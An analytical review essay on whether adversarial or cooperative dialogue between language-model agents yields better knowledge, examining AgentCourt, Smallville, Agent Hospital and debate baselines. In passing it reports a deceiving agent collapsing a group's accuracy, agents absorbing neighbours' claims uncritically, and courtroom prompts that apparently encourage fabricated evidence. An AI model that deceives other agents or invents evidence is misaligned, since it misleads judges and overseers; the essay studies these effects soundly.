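# Adversarial and cooperative dialogue between language-model agents: which produces better knowledge

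## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Since about 2023, researchers have built many systems in which language models converse with one another. The models oppose each other in some systems and pool what they know in others, and researchers disagree about which arrangement produces better knowledge. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated civil court in which two lawyer agents argue cases and keep notes on them. Agents in earlier simulations, such as a town of talking characters and a hospital of doctors and patients, improved by exchanging information cooperatively. Chen, Fan and colleagues conclude that the lawyer agents are better at improving themselves because their directly conflicting interests make their exchanges "more targeted".

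Adversarial dialogue could plausibly produce better knowledge than cooperative dialogue, because an opponent looks for weak points in an argument that a colleague may let pass. But an opponent, unlike a colleague, also has a reason to hide whatever hurts their own side. Evidence can help answer the question only once its terms are defined.

### Agents and what they remember

In this field, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory or tools, and a turn in an exchange. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the prompt (the text the model reads), handles the answer, runs any tools and keeps track of what has happened so far.

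The harness usually stores the memory of past cases, because the model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. After an agent finishes a case, the harness prompts the model to write down a lesson, such as that a supplier should produce the signed delivery note before arguing about price, and saves it in a file. This file is the agent's knowledge base. In a later case, the model writes a short search query, and the harness finds the few saved lessons closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them in its argument. Anyone can open the file and correct or delete an entry.

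Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces from any prompt. New weights can alter the model's behaviour everywhere, while a new stored note affects only the prompts to which the harness adds it. *ENGRAM* (2026) classifies self-improving agents by this distinction. Under its classification, an agent has not learned in its weights if developers train only the component that picks which notes to retrieve. AgentCourt's lawyers learn entirely through stored text.

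Storing memory in a model's weights and storing it as text both have weaknesses. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about a user into a model's weights. The model did well on recent material, but it forgot older facts and could not recognise when a fact was missing from the record. A text store still did better in those cases. But a larger knowledge base is not evidence of learning, because notes can also make performance worse. According to earlier work described in *Learning on the Job* (2026), notes written by one model can lower another model's score below what it reaches with no notes. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its notes into general lessons reached 43.2 per cent accuracy, against 76.6 per cent for an agent that kept the raw records of its attempts.

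### Three kinds of exchange, all called debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classifies exchanges by what each agent is supposed to achieve.

In a competitive debate, each agent must defend an assigned answer and tries to persuade a judge, the person or model that reads the exchange and picks an answer. An agent's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a consensus-seeking discussion, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own towards agreement. Both receive the same payoff, the probability that their answers match, whether or not that answer is right. In a collaborative debate, agents who disagree are asked to find the truth together. They may criticise, concede or keep their view, and the payoff of a message is the information it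 adds about the true answer beyond what has already been said.

In the collaborative debate that Chen, Niu and colleagues built, each debater still has an answer to defend, but its instructions also require it to test both sides, state the opponent's strongest correct point and name one way its own argument could fail. The researchers compare this to what the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe call an inquiry, a dialogue whose participants share the aim of establishing whether something is true. Competitive debate resembles what Walton and Krabbe call a persuasion dialogue.

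The payoffs are a theoretical description. In most of these systems, the agents get a paragraph of instructions, and experiments have to establish how far a model told to win behaves like a player who wants to win.

A disputed invoice shows the difference. A café hires a painter for €7,500. The painter bills €9,000, adding €1,500 for repairs to damaged plaster, and the café refuses to pay the extra. The file contains a contract clause that requires written approval for extra work, and an email in which the café's manager tells the painter to go ahead with the wall. Suppose the café owes the money because the contract elsewhere names the manager as the person who approves changes. Both agents have the whole file. Agent A initially thinks the café must pay, while Agent B has noticed the clause and thinks it doesn't have to.

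In a competitive debate, A must argue for payment and B against it, whatever each would conclude on its own. B quotes the clause and A answers with the email. B then objects that the email mentions no price and that a manager is not an owner. In response, A rereads the contract and finds the manager's name, so the judge ends up with a better case than either agent had at the start. But B might also confidently claim that emails never count as writing, and a careless judge might believe it.

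In a consensus-seeking discussion, A and B share their answers and reasons, and then each answers again. If B considers the email and changes its mind, they agree on the right answer. If A finds the clause decisive and disregards the email, they agree on the wrong one. A discussion that ends with both agents agreeing on a wrong answer is called an agreement trap.

In a collaborative debate, B might say that the clause rules out payment unless somebody approved the work in writing. A supplies the email. B concedes that this is written approval but doubts that the manager had the authority to give it, and A checks. The judge reads both the concession and the doubt. The risk is that B never questions the manager's authority, because its instructions give it no stake in doing so.

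Papers call all three of these "debate". *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. In one early paper the agents arrive at a common answer, in another they need not agree, and in a third they argue tit for tat before a judge. The systems also differ in who decides the outcome. The agents decide it themselves in 52.3 per cent of systems, most often by majority vote, and a judge decides it in 39.1 per cent. A finding that debate fails may therefore come from copies of one model moving each other towards agreement, which tells us little about agents that argue opposing sides, as lawyers do. Cooperation also includes more than debate. Agents that only pass information along are cooperating, but the survey excludes them because they do not discuss anything.

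### What "better knowledge" might mean

"Learning more" is just as slippery. It can refer to at least four results, and researchers measure them differently.

The most familiar meaning of "better knowledge" is a more accurate answer from the group. Discussion can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones, so judging its effect on accuracy requires counting both. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) replayed recorded debates between copies of the same model to see what would have happened if every group had kept its opening majority answer. That policy would have stopped 251 correct majorities from turning wrong, but it would also have prevented 804 corrections.

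Dialogue can also produce better knowledge by making a judge more accurate. In this case the agents may know the answer from the start, and the exchange succeeds if a judge who knows less can tell which of them is right. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

Another kind of knowledge is stored and carries over to new cases. *Memory Tax* (2026) tests for it by letting agents gather experience on one set of tasks, freezing their memory, and then trying them on tasks they have not met. It compares them with an agent that has no memory and one that only looks up similar past attempts. Distilled lessons could beat simple look-up on web tasks, but several memory methods did worse than look-up on tool-use tasks.

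Finally, agents may get better at winning, which sometimes helps the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that when debate misled human judges, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater who was right, so better advocacy could have helped. Without an opponent, better advocacy can mislead the judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

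Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Two agents can get the invoice right and still file a useless note about it. A lawyer agent that beats its earlier version may know more law, or may have learned a style that judges like. AgentCourt claims lasting improvement, which means stored knowledge and perhaps skill at winning. In 94.7 per cent of the systems that Motger and colleagues surveyed, however, agents remember only the current debate. Another 2.7 per cent keep text from one session to the next, and 2.0 per cent change the model's weights. Most research on debate therefore measures how an exchange affects one answer, not what the agents retain from it.

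### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of the two forms of dialogue should hold the model fixed. If the opposing pair runs on a stronger model than the cooperating pair, or mixes two models where the cooperating pair uses one, any gain may come from the models rather than the form of the exchange.

Computation is easier to overlook. Several agents talking for several rounds produce far more text than one agent answering once, and a single model also does better with more attempts. So a group has to beat a single-agent baseline, which is one model working alone, ideally with as much computation as the group used. A common baseline is self-consistency, which samples many answers to the same question from one model and takes the most frequent. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) notes that, in the work that introduced it, self-consistency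 alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

How much this matters is clear from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a re-examination of nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a group had beaten one pass through a single model. Against a baseline of repeated samples, 53 of those wins disappeared. One of the nine studies makes the mechanism easy to see. Averaged over its 14 pairings of model and test, a single run scored 67.0 per cent and a five-agent debate 71.5 per cent, which looks like a success for debate. But a plain majority vote over the five debaters' opening answers, before any of them had read another's, scored 74.7 per cent. The agents would have done better to vote and go home. (Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is no estimate for the whole field.)

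Counting calls to the model understates the cost of talk, because agents also have to read one another. For K agents over T rounds, where each agent rereads only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the number of single samples that would use as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write):

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. A debate with five agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples. In his own experiment with a small 2024 model, this came to about 22 samples. The debate scored 56.7 per cent on a hard multiple-choice test, against 58.1 per cent for self-consistency, a difference within the noise. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, against 2.4 per cent for five independent answers, so the agreement trap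 is common enough to measure.

Results differ among other studies that match compute. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran three agents for three rounds on each of 23 models. The three agents beat a lone agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tests, but had no advantage on any test over a vote among nine samples. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points at comparable compute. Any effect is small, and an experiment that ignores compute could easily miss it or show one that doesn't exist.

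The cooperative and adversarial setups must also give the agents the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent reads the same file, their conversation cannot add information about the answer and can only help them make better use of the information they already have. If the cooperating agents have different documents to pool while the opposing agents have identical ones, the experiment measures access to documents.

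Experiments with a judge also need a carefully chosen baseline. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the original form of consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, and gets double the word limit so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant is made to argue for wrong answers and nobody contradicts it. They also test open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, add double consultancy, where the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer and neither consultant replies to the other. If debate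 still does better than double consultancy, the benefit comes from rebuttal, since the judge has read both sides in either condition.

Testing AgentCourt's claim requires a cooperative control. Two identical pairs of agents would work through the same cases, with the same number of turns and the same routine for writing notes. Only their instructions would differ, with one pair trying to win and the other working out together what the law requires. Researchers would then freeze both knowledge bases and test them on new cases. Chen, Fan and colleagues compare their lawyers with the unimproved model, that model plus a retrieval system, a stronger general model and specialised legal models, but not with a pair of cooperating lawyers. A gain over all the models they tested against could therefore come from a thousand cases' worth of notes, whether the agents competed or cooperated.

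## What agents learn in cooperative simulations

Chen, Fan and colleagues name a simulated town and the learning method of a simulated hospital as two earlier systems whose agents communicate cooperatively. Agents in the town pass on news. Agents in the hospital get better at medicine, but cooperation contributes little to that improvement, which comes mostly from an answer key.

### A town where news travels

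In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 characters into Smallville, a town that looks like a simple video game. Each character ran on a version of ChatGPT and started with one paragraph about its job, habits and acquaintances. One was a pharmacist who loved his family and discussed local politics with a colleague. The characters walked around, noticed things and talked for two simulated days.

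The harness writes whatever an agent perceives into a memory stream, a dated list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon grows too long for a prompt. Before the agent acts or speaks, the harness therefore scores every memory and passes on only the highest-ranked ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The harness scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, scales each score to between 0 and 1, and weights the three equally. The unscaled recency score falls by half a per cent for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the memory, so about 89 per cent of it remains after a day. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is closeness in meaning to the current situation, so a memory of breakfast scores low when the conversation is about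 a chemistry test. None of the three scores depends on whether the memory is true, so a dramatic rumour from this morning can outrank a dull fact from yesterday.

Agents also draw conclusions from their memories, and Park and colleagues call this reflection. An agent reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks for three questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes general insights and cites the memories behind them. The harness adds these insights to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. When Klaus, a student, has only raw observations and is asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he names the dormitory neighbour he passes most often. With reflection, he picks Maria, who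 shares his interest in research.

Planning keeps behaviour consistent over a day. Without a plan, Klaus eats lunch at noon, half past twelve and one. The model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these down into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Agents can drop a plan when they see something worth reacting to, such as an acquaintance. If they decide to talk, the model writes each line of the conversation from what the speaker remembers about the other agent. The conversation then enters both agents' memories, which allows news to spread.

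To measure how information spread, Park and colleagues told only Isabella that she was going to hold a Valentine's Day party and only Sam that he was running for mayor. After two days they interviewed all 25 agents and checked every "yes" against the conversations in that agent's memory. Thirteen agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. None of them had made it up. The number of pairs who knew of each other grew from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222, a rise in network density from 0.167 to 0.74. Of the agents' 453 answers about whether they knew particular neighbours, 6 (1.3 per cent) were hallucinated.

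That low figure excludes embellishments. Isabella correctly reported that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko said that a neighbour named Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Agents also did not always act on what they knew. Of the twelve who had heard about the party from Isabella or others, five came. Three of the rest had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

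Park and colleagues built the town to test whether agents behave believably. In their main experiment, 100 people ranked interview answers by believability, and the full system beat versions without reflection, planning or memory. By that standard, the painter who misses the party because he is busy with his next show counts as a success, since his behaviour is believable. Park and colleagues could measure how far two simple facts spread through the town, but they had no measure of expertise. Klaus, for example, spends hours on a research paper about gentrification, but nobody tested whether he understood the subject any better afterwards.

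The agents were also too agreeable, which Park and colleagues suspect was due to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and by the end she described herself as very interested in literature. Agents that absorb their neighbours' interests so easily may absorb their neighbours' mistakes too, but the researchers didn't test this, because both of the facts they planted were true.

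### A hospital with an answer key

*Agent Hospital* does measure expertise. Its latest version (Li, Lai et al., 2025) describes a simulated hospital with 42 doctor agents and four nurse agents, covering 339 diseases. A language model generates each patient with the help of a medical knowledge base, starting from the disease. For shingles, for example, it adds a fitting age, a history of chickenpox, a blistering rash and laboratory results. The simulator keeps the name of the disease but hides it from both the patient agent and the doctor agent.

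The doctor agents learn through MedAgent-Zero, a method that adds to two stores of text without changing the model's weights.

1. The harness searches the doctor's case base for similar patients whom the doctor diagnosed correctly, and its experience base for rules drawn from past mistakes. Three cases and four rules worked best in tests, and adding more of either lowered accuracy.
2. The doctor agent reads these together with the symptoms and test results, and names a disease.
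3. The simulator compares the answer with the disease it assigned at the start. If they match, the case joins the case base.
4. If the doctor said chickenpox, the model sees the correct answer next to its own and writes a rule for avoiding the mistake.
5. The doctor tries the same patient again with the rule in its prompt. If it now gets the answer right, the rule joins the experience base. Otherwise the harness discards it.

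The retest in the last step is weaker than it looks, because a rule may simply name the right answer. One of Li, Lai and colleagues' example rules is to avoid diagnosing chickenpox instead of shingles and to consider the varicella-zoster virus, which causes both diseases. They also test rules on questions drawn from medical documents, which is a better check. Even so, some bad rules probably got through. Accuracy in the cardiology department dropped markedly between the 12,000th and the 14,000th patient, and Li, Lai and colleagues suggest that unhelpful rules were the reason.

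After 20,000 practice patients per department, the doctors' average accuracy on new simulated patients rose from 76.98 to 95.31 per cent for diagnosis and from 66.14 to 98.76 per cent for choosing the right examination. But the same generator produced the practice and test patients, so a doctor could score well by learning patterns specific to that generator. Physician agents in a later simulation, *OpenHospital* (2026), improved less, from 48.11 to 57.34 per cent in diagnosis over 22 batches of training.

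MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, comes from outside the simulator. Li, Lai and colleagues compared their method with a model that answered directly, a model that reasoned step by step, MedAgents (where several specialist agents work on a question together) and Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method that uses no simulated hospital.

| Accuracy on MedQA, per cent | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | MedAgents | Medprompt | MedAgent-Zero |
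|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.29 | 64.02 | 66.30 | 73.76 | 74.31 |
| GPT-4 | 78.16 | 83.11 | 84.45 | 89.47 | 89.71 |
| GPT-4o | 88.22 | 90.42 | 89.24 | 91.52 | 92.22 |
| o1-preview | 95.05 | – | – | 95.36 | 96.15 |

MedAgent-Zero scores highest with every model, so some of what the doctors stored is useful outside the simulator. The case base and the experience base both contribute. Used alone with GPT-4o, they gave 90.65 and 91.36 per cent respectively. But the gain over a direct answer shrinks from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to about one with o1-preview, and the lead over Medprompt is less than a point with every model.

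Doctor agents may not learn all of this from treating patients. They also "read" outside working hours, when a model turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions for the case base. In one worked example on MedQA, a retrieved "case" is a question about the most common cause of hyperthyroidism, which looks more like it came from this reading than from treating a patient.

The simulator compares a doctor agent's diagnosis with the patient's stored disease, which is how the agent learns that it was wrong. The first version of *Agent Hospital* (2024) states that an answer is correct only if it names the patient's actual disease. Li, Lai and colleagues point out that human doctors often never find out whether a treatment worked, and they present the easy feedback as an advantage of the simulation.

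Cooperation plays a much smaller part. Patients describe their symptoms and nurses send them to a department, but each doctor has its own case base and experience base, so one doctor's mistake teaches the others nothing. Li, Lai and colleagues list the lack of consultation between departments as a limitation. Steps 1 to 5 would run as before if a file of symptoms and test results replaced the whole conversation. They could not run without the stored disease, because the harness uses it to decide which cases to keep and which rules to discard. Cooperation therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the learning, but this conclusion rests on how the method works, because nobody has run an experiment that removes either the conversation or the stored disease and keeps the other.

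MedAgents, the only system in the table whose doctors confer, provides little evidence that cooperation helps. It beat step-by-step reasoning by 2.3 points with GPT-3.5 and by 1.3 with GPT-4, but trailed it by 1.2 points with GPT-4o. It also keeps no personal memory from case to case, so it is a poor test of lasting knowledge.

*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of memory and consultation. The doctor agent starts with a brief complaint and can question the patient, order tests, call in a consultant or give a final diagnosis. A manager agent that holds the reference diagnosis scores the result and writes short if-then rules for later cases. On 200 new cases, a doctor with rules from 500 earlier cases needed 0.915 fewer turns on average than a doctor without memory. Its overall score, which is clinical quality minus penalties incurred during the case, rose by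 0.0483. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.02, so using fewer turns accounts for about 0.018 of the gain, and better answers or less wasteful testing account for the rest. Calling in a consultant mainly changed how the doctor used its turns and tests, while the lasting gain again came from rules written by an agent that knew the correct diagnosis. Zhang tested memory and consultation on different cases, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

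### Error in larger groups

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested how well a group of agents can establish facts when they have no answer key and some of what they tell each other may be false. Each agent saw only part of the events in a story. The agents then exchanged testimony and voted on what had happened. When all of them were honest, a majority voted for the truth in 72.5 per cent of 360 runs. With one deceiver in the group, the figure was 14.17 per cent, even without counting the deceiver's vote. About 85 per cent of the final gap was already there when the agents first read one another's testimony. DeepSeek-v4-pro's errors concentrated on one wrong answer, while Grok-4.5 more often answered "unknown", which a reader can recognise as a failure.

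According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), false claims spread because agents use each other's statements as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and agents store unverified claims and reuse them later. All of this can happen in Smallville, because its memory stream records what a neighbour says along with everything else and does not lower a memory's score when the source is unreliable.

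Adding more agents helps only if they contribute independent information and the others take it into account. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the classical result that a large society converges on the truth if and only if no single member stays too influential as the society grows. This result assumes that members weigh all the information they receive through their network. Language-model agents do not, and a group that copies its most visible members can become confident in a wrong answer.

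Agents on MoltBook, the largest platform researchers have tested, barely responded to each other. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this social network of more than two million agents by planting posts that contained tasks with known answers: hard examination questions, facts scattered over several contributions, and simple counting games. On the hard questions, the society did far worse than a single frontier model. Agents rarely combined the scattered facts, mostly because nobody replied to the post, but when they did reply, they often combined them correctly. These results are evidence against the idea that knowledge accumulates by itself in a big enough crowd, but not against teams of agents instructed to cooperate, because MoltBook's agents had no shared task and no obligation to read each other.

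Cooperating agents can, then, spread true facts and often piece together partial evidence, as long as they are all honest. Neither the town nor the hospital simulation included adversarial agents for comparison, so they don't show whether cooperating agents learn less than opponents. Such a comparison would be easy to add to Agent Hospital. Before the simulator reveals the disease, a second doctor would argue for a rival diagnosis. In a control group, the second doctor would help with the first one's reasoning, and everything else would stay the same. Comparing Agent Hospital with AgentCourt can't isolate the effect of opposition, because the two also differ in subject and feedback. The doctors check their answers against a stored diagnosis, while the lawyers reflect on a trial that a simulated judge has decided.

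## AgentCourt: lawyers who learn by opposing each other

After each trial, AgentCourt's lawyers write notes that also cover what the other side did well. Chen, Fan and colleagues call this method adversarial evolution, or AdvEvol, and credit it with improving the lawyers. They published versions of the system in 2024 and 2025, with different models and mostly different tests.

### One dispute, from complaint to notes

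Chen, Fan and colleagues collected 10,000 civil judgments from a public Chinese website of court judgments, kept the 1,389 that contained both the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's answer, and grouped similar ones to get 1,000 varied cases. A language model then anonymised and rewrote the texts. The lawyers start from only the complaint and the defence, and AgentCourt does not use the real court's decision, which the judgment also records.

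One printed example is a quarrel about freight. A company had shipped goods and said that its two agents told the carrier to release the cargo against its instructions, so that it lost control of the goods and could not collect payment. It sued for $27,509.40, plus 5,000 yuan in travel expenses and the costs of the case. This was a test case, but practice cases follow the same procedure:

1. The clerk opens the trial. The plaintiff's lawyer reads the complaint and the defendant's lawyer reads the defence, which in this case denies that there was any contract.
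2. The judge turns the two statements into a list of disputed points. The freight lawyers argued about the contract, the cause of the loss, the travel expenses and the court costs.
3. In the 2024 procedure, each lawyer then presents evidence and responds to the other's.
4. The lawyers debate for a fixed number of rounds. Before each turn, the model decides which of the lawyer's knowledge bases to search.
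5. The judge gives a verdict.
6. Both lawyers reflect on the trial and add to their knowledge bases. They may be on either side in the next case, because the system assigns the roles at random.

Some details of the prompts affect what the lawyers can learn. Each lawyer's prompt names a role and describes whom the lawyer represents but offers no reward for winning, so the "conflicting interests" consist of a job description. The prompt also includes an instruction to introduce new supporting evidence when possible. Since the file holds little beyond the two pleadings, this seems to encourage the lawyers to make evidence up. The judge reads the proceedings and an instruction that the decision should fit realistic circumstances. It has no knowledge base, so it cannot look up an article that a lawyer cites.

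### Three knowledge bases and their update rules

Each lawyer's knowledge consists of a regulations memory R, an experience base E and a case library C. After case t, the lawyer updates all three:

R(t+1) = refine(R(t), R_direct, R_reflect)

E(t+1) = refine(E(t), E_self, E_adv)

C(t+1) = refine(C(t), c_new)

"Refine" and the operations that produce its inputs are requests to the language model, and no formula determines what the model writes, so the procedure is less exact than the notation makes it look.

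R_direct contains the legal provisions that came up in the trial, and R_reflect contains others that the model identifies as relevant when it reviews the trial. The new entry in the case library, c_new, is a structured summary with the background, the type of dispute, three to five keywords, points for a quick reaction and possible lines of response. A lawyer who later gets another shipping dispute can retrieve it.

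The lawyers are supposed to learn from opposing each other through the experience base. In E_self, the lawyer reflects on its own case, covering what the dispute was about, what to focus on next time and how to keep the argument coherent. In E_adv, the lawyer is prompted to describe how the opponent applied the law, how it built its argument and which of its expressions were persuasive. After losing the freight case, for example, the defendants' lawyer might write in E_self that it should settle whether a contract existed before it argues about travel expenses, and in E_adv that the opponent tied every claim to a named document.

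Only E_adv needs a second lawyer, and that lawyer doesn't have to be an opponent, because an agent could ask the same three questions about a colleague who was helping it. Any special benefit of conflict would have to come from what an opponent says in the debate that a colleague would not. Both lawyers run on the same model and differ only in their roles and accumulated notes.

Lessons from the opponent also enter the regulations memory. One of that memory's prompts is for listing the laws the opponent cited, and another is for scoring the opponent's professionalism, logic and expression. The effect of learning from the opponent is therefore harder to isolate than the separation of E_self and E_adv suggests.

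The update rules do not test whether a lesson is true, even with a retest like Agent Hospital's. They also do not take the verdict as a separate input, so the model can at most read it at the end of the transcript. The prompt's criteria for assessing a lawyer's use of a law are relevance, persuasiveness and how well the opponent responded. A made-up article of law that nobody challenged could do well on all three.

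### The 2024 version

In the first version, all the agents ran on ERNIE-Speed-128K, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Chen, Fan and colleagues put two lawyers, A and B, through the thousand cases and then tested them on four tasks from LawBench, an existing collection of Chinese legal tests. These are the scores when the prompt contained no worked example:

| LawBench task | Before practice | Lawyer A | Lawyer B |
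|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article of law | 16.84 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| Identifying the focus of a dispute | 18.4 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Identifying the topic of an issue | 31.2 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Answering a request for advice | 16.74 | 18.15 | 18.34 |

Both lawyers improved slightly on every task. On the second task, A gained one point and finished 2.2 points behind B, who had argued the other side in the same trials. The gap between two learners can therefore be larger than the amount one of them improved. With one worked example in the prompt, A did better than B on two of the four tasks, so B was not consistently better.

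The more convincing evidence came from human judges. Practised and unpractised lawyer agents argued 62 real cases twice, swapping sides, which produced 124 debate records. Five legal experts, with seven years' experience on average, read every record without knowing which agent had practised. They decided by majority vote which agent had shown more cognitive agility (grasping and answering the other side's points), professional knowledge and logical rigour. The practised agent won on agility in 72 of the 124 records, on knowledge in 86 and on logic in 79.

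If the two lawyers were equally good, 86 or more wins would be very unlikely. The 72 wins on agility are weaker evidence. A simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that equally good lawyers would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. This is a slight problem for the theory that the lawyers learn from opposition, because a thousand arguments should first train agility, meaning the ability to respond to an opponent.

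It is also unclear where the 62 cases came from. The dataset has 1,000 training cases and 50 test cases, so at least 12 of the 62 must have come from outside the test set. If some were training cases, the practised lawyers already had notes on some of the disputes they argued.

The two versions of the paper attribute the same LawBench results to different models. The 2025 version labels them as GPT-4o-mini (a small model from OpenAI) before and after practice, but all eight numbers match, to the second decimal, those the earlier version gives for the unpractised ERNIE lawyer and Lawyer B. Two different companies' models would not match on eight measurements by accident, so one of the tables is almost certainly mislabelled. Until Chen, Fan and colleagues clear this up, the LawBench scores are poor evidence about either model, though the experts' votes are unaffected.

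### The 2025 version

GPT-4o-mini plays every role in the second version. Simulating the thousand cases took seven days and produced a lawyer called GPT-4o-mini-1000. Legal professionals from a law firm compared it with other models in 40 cases, 20 on each side, covering contracts, torts, family matters and property. GPT-4o-mini also evaluated debates by the same criteria. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of debates that the practised lawyer won, first according to the humans and then according to GPT-4o-mini. The remaining debates were ties or losses.

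| Opponent | Agility | Knowledge | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 / 45.0 | 72.5 / 60.0 | 60.0 / 62.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 70.0 / 57.5 | 70.0 / 60.0 | 52.5 / 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 60.0 | 75.0 / 72.5 | 65.0 / 52.5 |
| HanFei-7B | 92.5 / 77.5 | 92.5 / 70.0 | 85.0 / 72.5 |
| LawyerLLaMA-13B | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 75.0 |
| ChatLaw-33B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 92.5 |

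The last three opponents are specialised Chinese legal models, and beating them shows little because they can barely sustain a courtroom exchange. GPT-4o-mini with retrieval is a more informative opponent. It searches the database of cases but has not practised on them, so comparing it with the practised lawyer separates the benefit of having relevant text from the benefit of having argued and reflected. The human evaluators still preferred the practised lawyer, clearly on agility and knowledge but in only 21 of 40 debates on logic.

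More practice helped up to a point. Against a lawyer with 200 practice cases, the thousand-case lawyer won 65 per cent of the human comparisons on agility, 80 per cent on knowledge and 60 per cent on logic. Against one with 500 cases, the figures were 57.5, 52.5 and 40 per cent. Chen, Fan and colleagues suggest that gains in professional knowledge may level off. I would expect this if the lawyers were building a library of common provisions and dispute types, because only a limited number are worth adding. An opponent that kept getting stronger should keep providing new lessons, but 40 cases are too few to settle the matter.

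The researchers also removed one knowledge base at a time. According to the human evaluators, the complete lawyer won these shares of its debates against the reduced versions:

| Removed | Agility | Knowledge | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations memory | 57.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Experience base | 62.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Case library | 52.5 | 60.0 | 52.5 |

With 40 debates per comparison, a win rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is too wide to rank the three with confidence. The experience base, which holds most of what the lawyer learned from opponents, doesn't stand out from the other two. Removing it also removes both E_self and E_adv, so even a large drop in performance would not have shown which of them mattered.

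### Eighty right answers out of 124

Win rates measure how good an impression a lawyer makes. Chen, Fan and colleagues built a test with right answers, CourtBench, which consists of 124 multiple-choice questions. Each presents a case, what the judge and lawyers have said so far, and four possible responses. GPT-4o-mini drafted the questions from real cases, and senior lawyers checked and revised them.

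| Model | Correct answers out of 124 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini-1000 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 |
| LawyerLLaMA-13B | 42 |
| HanFei-7B | 33 |
| ChatLaw-33B | 1 |

Guessing would yield about 31 correct answers, so ChatLaw's single correct answer reflects a failure to produce valid answers more than a lack of legal knowledge. The "12.1%" improvement that Chen, Fan and colleagues report in their abstract is a gain of 12.1 percentage points, from 65 correct answers to 80. Plain retrieval accounts for seven of those fifteen additional correct answers, so practice accounts for at most eight.

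How likely is a gap of this size if the two models are really equally good? A rough answer treats the two sets of answers as independent samples and divides the difference in accuracy by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is 124. For the practised lawyer against plain GPT-4o-mini, the difference is 0.121 and the standard error 0.063, so z = 1.93 and the p-value is about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. Against GPT-4o-mini with retrieval, the difference is 0.065 and the standard error 0.062, so z = 1.04 and p is about 0.30. If the two were equally accurate, a gap of eight questions or more in either direction would occur by chance in roughly three comparisons out of ten. Chen, Fan and colleagues write that their lawyer is "significantly outperforming" both baselines, but by this calculation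 its lead over the retrieval baseline is not statistically significant.

The calculation is only approximate because both models answered the same questions. A paired test would count only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the practised lawyer got right every question that the retrieval version did, plus eight more, the exact p-value would be 0.008, and the gain would be statistically significant. If it instead gained 18 questions and lost 10, the net gain would still be eight, but p would be about 0.18. The published totals are compatible with either case, and telling them apart would require the per-question results.

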